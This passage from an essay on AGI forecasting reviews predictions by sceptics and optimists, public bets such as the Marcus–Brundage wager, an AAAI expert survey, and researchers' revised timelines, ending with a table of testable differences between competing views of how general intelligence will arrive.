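More recent sceptics have made similar mistakes about language models. In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that text could never teach a model, even a "GPT-5000", what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table, because nobody bothers to write it down. GPT-4, released 14 months later, could answer such questions. This refutes his claim about what text contains, but not his broader view that a machine needs a world model to act well. It is too early to judge his January 2025 forecast that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use the current kind of language model as the central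 component of an AI system.

Gary Marcus's record is more mixed. His best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. He has since said it was aimed at the idea that larger pretraining runs would be enough. Read that way, the essay fits OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, which came mostly from later stages of training, but not the faster pretraining gains of 2026. He also made seven forecasts about GPT-4 in December 2022. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus (2025) judged that the first six had largely held for every model released in 2024. The seventh, that language models would turn out to be only part of what AGI requires, was still pending.

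Some of Marcus's claims have no date. After Apple's researchers found that reasoning models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, he called the chances of such models reaching AGI "truly remote" in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*. Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* reports Marcus's view that the technology behind AI agents would never deliver what companies had promised. Agents have since done all the engineering for a research project over several days, but they judged their own results badly, so both sides can claim some support. A claim that machines will never do something can be proved wrong on any day but can't be confirmed by any date. Sceptics who make such claims therefore tend to accumulate failed predictions, while optimists who name a year risk only one failure per forecast.

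### Deadlines for AGI

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* describes Marcus's offer to bet against this and an investor's subsequent offer to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk did not take the bet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) had earlier challenged his forecast of AGI by 2029 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. That forecast is still open.

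Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects many such forecasts. She scored those due by the end of 2025, and several others have come due since or soon will.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Musk (2024): AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Mostly false, according to Taylor |
| Aidan McLau (2024): 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics | End of 2025 | Missed; OpenAI's AI solved one about ten months later |
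| Victor Taelin (2024): his company will have AGI, meaning a program that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does | End of 2025 | Missed; other companies' systems probably passed this mark in 2026 |
| Eric Schmidt (2025): world-class AI mathematicians within a year | 2026 | Roughly right |
| OpenAI (2025): AI capable of "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Right, but far too cautious |
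| Emad Mostaque (2025): AI better, faster and cheaper at any job done on a screen | End of 2026 | Almost certainly false |

The forecasts about mathematics were right or about a year early, much closer than Simon's, which was off by thirty years. The forecasts about everything at once failed. We would expect this if checkable problems are easier for machines than open-ended ones. Taelin's case also shows that whether a forecast came true can depend heavily on how it defines AGI. Machines now prove very hard theorems in a proof assistant, but few people would call that AGI.

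Taylor found that most of the forecasts for 2025 overestimated progress. She warns that the sample is biased because optimists are more likely to make striking forecasts about the near future. Her own forecast was too pessimistic. She had expected language models to still fail in 2025 at a certain word puzzle, or at least at something similar that people find easy, and later wrote that she had underestimated reasoning models.

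Sceptics have correctly predicted every year that AGI would not arrive that year, but each correct prediction is only weak evidence for their view. Suppose an optimist gives AGI a 10% chance each year and a sceptic gives it practically none. One year without AGI favours the sceptic by a factor of about 1.1 (1 ÷ 0.9), and ten such years by a factor of 2.9 (1 ÷ 0.9¹⁰). The long wait since the 1960s counts heavily against Simon's confidence, but much less against someone whose predictions of AGI began in 2023.

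The same applies to forecasters' scores of their own predictions. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" forecasts for 2025 as correct, including that AGI would not arrive. For 2026 he expected more work on world models and on combining neural networks with symbols, and the money going into companies such as LeCun's supports that forecast. He also repeated that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and doubted that many people would still publicly disagree, but several prominent forecasters publicly disagreed within a year.

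Forecasts that give a range are more informative. *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on an effective altruism forum, gives a low and a high estimate for each kind of task. With five months of the year left, the post judged that AI had probably met the low estimate for making computer games but had clearly not met the high one, which was a text adventure with ten hours of excellent play made from a one-paragraph request.

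### Two bets

In 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* lists milestones including a gold medal in a machine version of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away, and very few serious mistakes by Tesla's self-driving software. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the pair would win if at most one of the milestones occurred by the end of 2025.

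Barnett and Besiroglu appear to have lost their bet. Models scored very highly on the list's test of competition mathematics by 2024 and reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2025, though a strict judge could object that the machine version of the Olympiad required formal proofs. Yet they were right that AGI would not arrive by then. Like Hofstadter, they had picked signs of general intelligence that machines could show without having it.

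Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage tried to avoid this problem by choosing a wider range of tasks. Under the terms that Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out in December 2024, Brundage wins if AI can do eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
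- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

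The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. Developers may adapt a system to each task, but they should not need ten completely separate systems. The guideline for each task is about $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks. The two men left out robotics because Brundage had paid less attention to it and they did not want the result to depend on hardware.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, while Marcus risks $2,000. Brundage's side is a good bet only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%. Early forecasts from 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%.

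At the end of 2025 Taylor thought AI could perhaps manage the reading task but could not do four of the ten tasks. The mathematical task now looks much closer, since Claude helped to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a computer could check. But even if AI does the seven easier tasks, Brundage also needs it to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. The proof may not count as such a discovery, because a mathematician guided the work and the judges would have to decide whether settling an old conjecture is "paradigm-shifting".

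Both men agree that eight successes out of ten would be strong evidence of generality. Fewer than eight would be weaker evidence against it, because hardly any person could manage eight either.

### A survey and some changes of mind

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in which 76% of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). The survey accompanied a report on the future of AI research, and the 76% figure is one of those most quoted by sceptics and by people who think an idea is missing. The Decoder gives the sample as 475 people, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* adds that 19%, only about 90 people, worked for companies.

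The survey question's wording limits what the figure can support. The question covers all current approaches, not only language models, but it is only about scaling them and sets no date. Somebody who expected AGI within five years through one new idea could have answered "very unlikely". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates two questions that such surveys combine: whether scaling will keep improving capabilities, and whether those capabilities will ever amount to general intelligence.

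The panel behind the report worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, so the answers may be out of date. A later panel of experts, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from 2%. That forecast is about how much AI will be used, not which methods lead to AGI, so it doesn't show whether the earlier answers still hold.

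Some people have since changed their views. Dwarkesh Patel earlier put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, according to Limitless Podcast. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by October 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

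Patel accepts Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields, but replies that AI solved the prize problem without being able to do either. Patel also thinks this limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because companies want recipes that make training more efficient and don't much care whether anybody understands the theory. This argument, like Todd's similar one, is less convincing where research depends on judgement.

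The change is smaller than it looks in one respect, because Patel (2026) still maintains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models lack basic learning abilities that people have. Patel has therefore not adopted the view that scale is enough, but now claims that AI systems will soon be able to find what is missing.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has changed position less. A 2025 interview with Erdil and Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. By November 2026, Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to produce extreme superintelligence within three years. In the same debate, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep accelerating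 research without much more computing power.

The summary of the debate sets a rough deadline of 2029 and says Erdil puts the probability that AI will surpass every human expert by then at 20%. If it does, this will favour Kokotajlo's view by at least 50 to 20, a factor of 2.5. If it doesn't, this will favour Erdil's by at least 80 to 50, a factor of 1.6. Erdil also forecast that by the end of 2027, AI should be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

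*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several other people who revised their forecasts that month, after METR reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Since they were reacting to the same news, their revisions are not independent evidence.

### Where the views differ about the next few years

Robots offer one test of transfer. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes Anthropic's tests of its models on tasks with a four-legged robot. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone, and people working with it took 181 minutes to finish the set. In May 2026 Opus 4.7 did all but one alone in under ten minutes. Clark credits the scaling up of general-purpose models, although the newer model probably also had better training. Advocates of scale would expect more results like this, while those who think many parts are missing would expect each new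 kind of robot to need its own engineering.

The evidence on learning efficiency is less favourable to scale. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of whether AI gets better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. The results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. If fixing this weakness takes a new learning method rather than larger models, that would support the view that general intelligence requires a missing idea and not just more scale.

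In Taylor's collection, Bob McGrew and Sutton make opposing forecasts about new designs. McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expects transformers, large-scale pretraining and reasoning to still be the fundamental ideas in 2035. He expects no new trends beyond these and the use of more kinds of data. Sutton expects language models to lose their place at the leading edge within about a decade. They would need to agree beforehand on what counts as new, because both might claim to be right if a future system kept the transformer but added a new way of learning.

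In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested testing whether an AGI can come up with a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis, not just prove it. He guessed that this was three to five years away. AI has now helped with the proof. Sceptics expect people to keep supplying the important questions.

Each view has a vague version that no result could contradict. Sceptics can stretch "closed" to cover whatever has happened, and advocates of scale can do the same with "search and learning". People who think an idea is missing can always say that the latest advance was not the one they meant. The view that many parts are missing is the hardest to test, because nobody has listed the parts and almost any useful tool could be one of them. The table gives the most testable version of each view.

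| Question | Narrow success says little | Scale is enough | One idea is missing | Many parts are missing | Do the views differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does skill transfer to unfamiliar, open-ended tasks? | Weakly; people still have to frame the tasks | Yes, increasingly, with little special training | Only partly, until someone finds the idea | Task by task, as developers add tools | **Yes** |
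| Do systems learn new skills from as little experience as people? | Too vague: fast learning within a fixed problem would fit | Yes, as present methods grow | Not until a new method appears, then quickly | Gradually, through better memory and other additions | **Yes**, except for the sceptics |
| Do leading systems need a new architecture? | Too vague: the view concerns who frames problems, not design | No; they still use today's main ideas | Yes; a new design or learning method overtakes them | Language models remain, as one part among several | **Yes**, if people define "new" in advance |
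| Do machines choose problems that specialists adopt as their own? | Rarely | Yes, increasingly | Too vague: it depends on the idea | Too vague: nobody has said which part would do this | **Yes**, between sceptics and advocates of scale |
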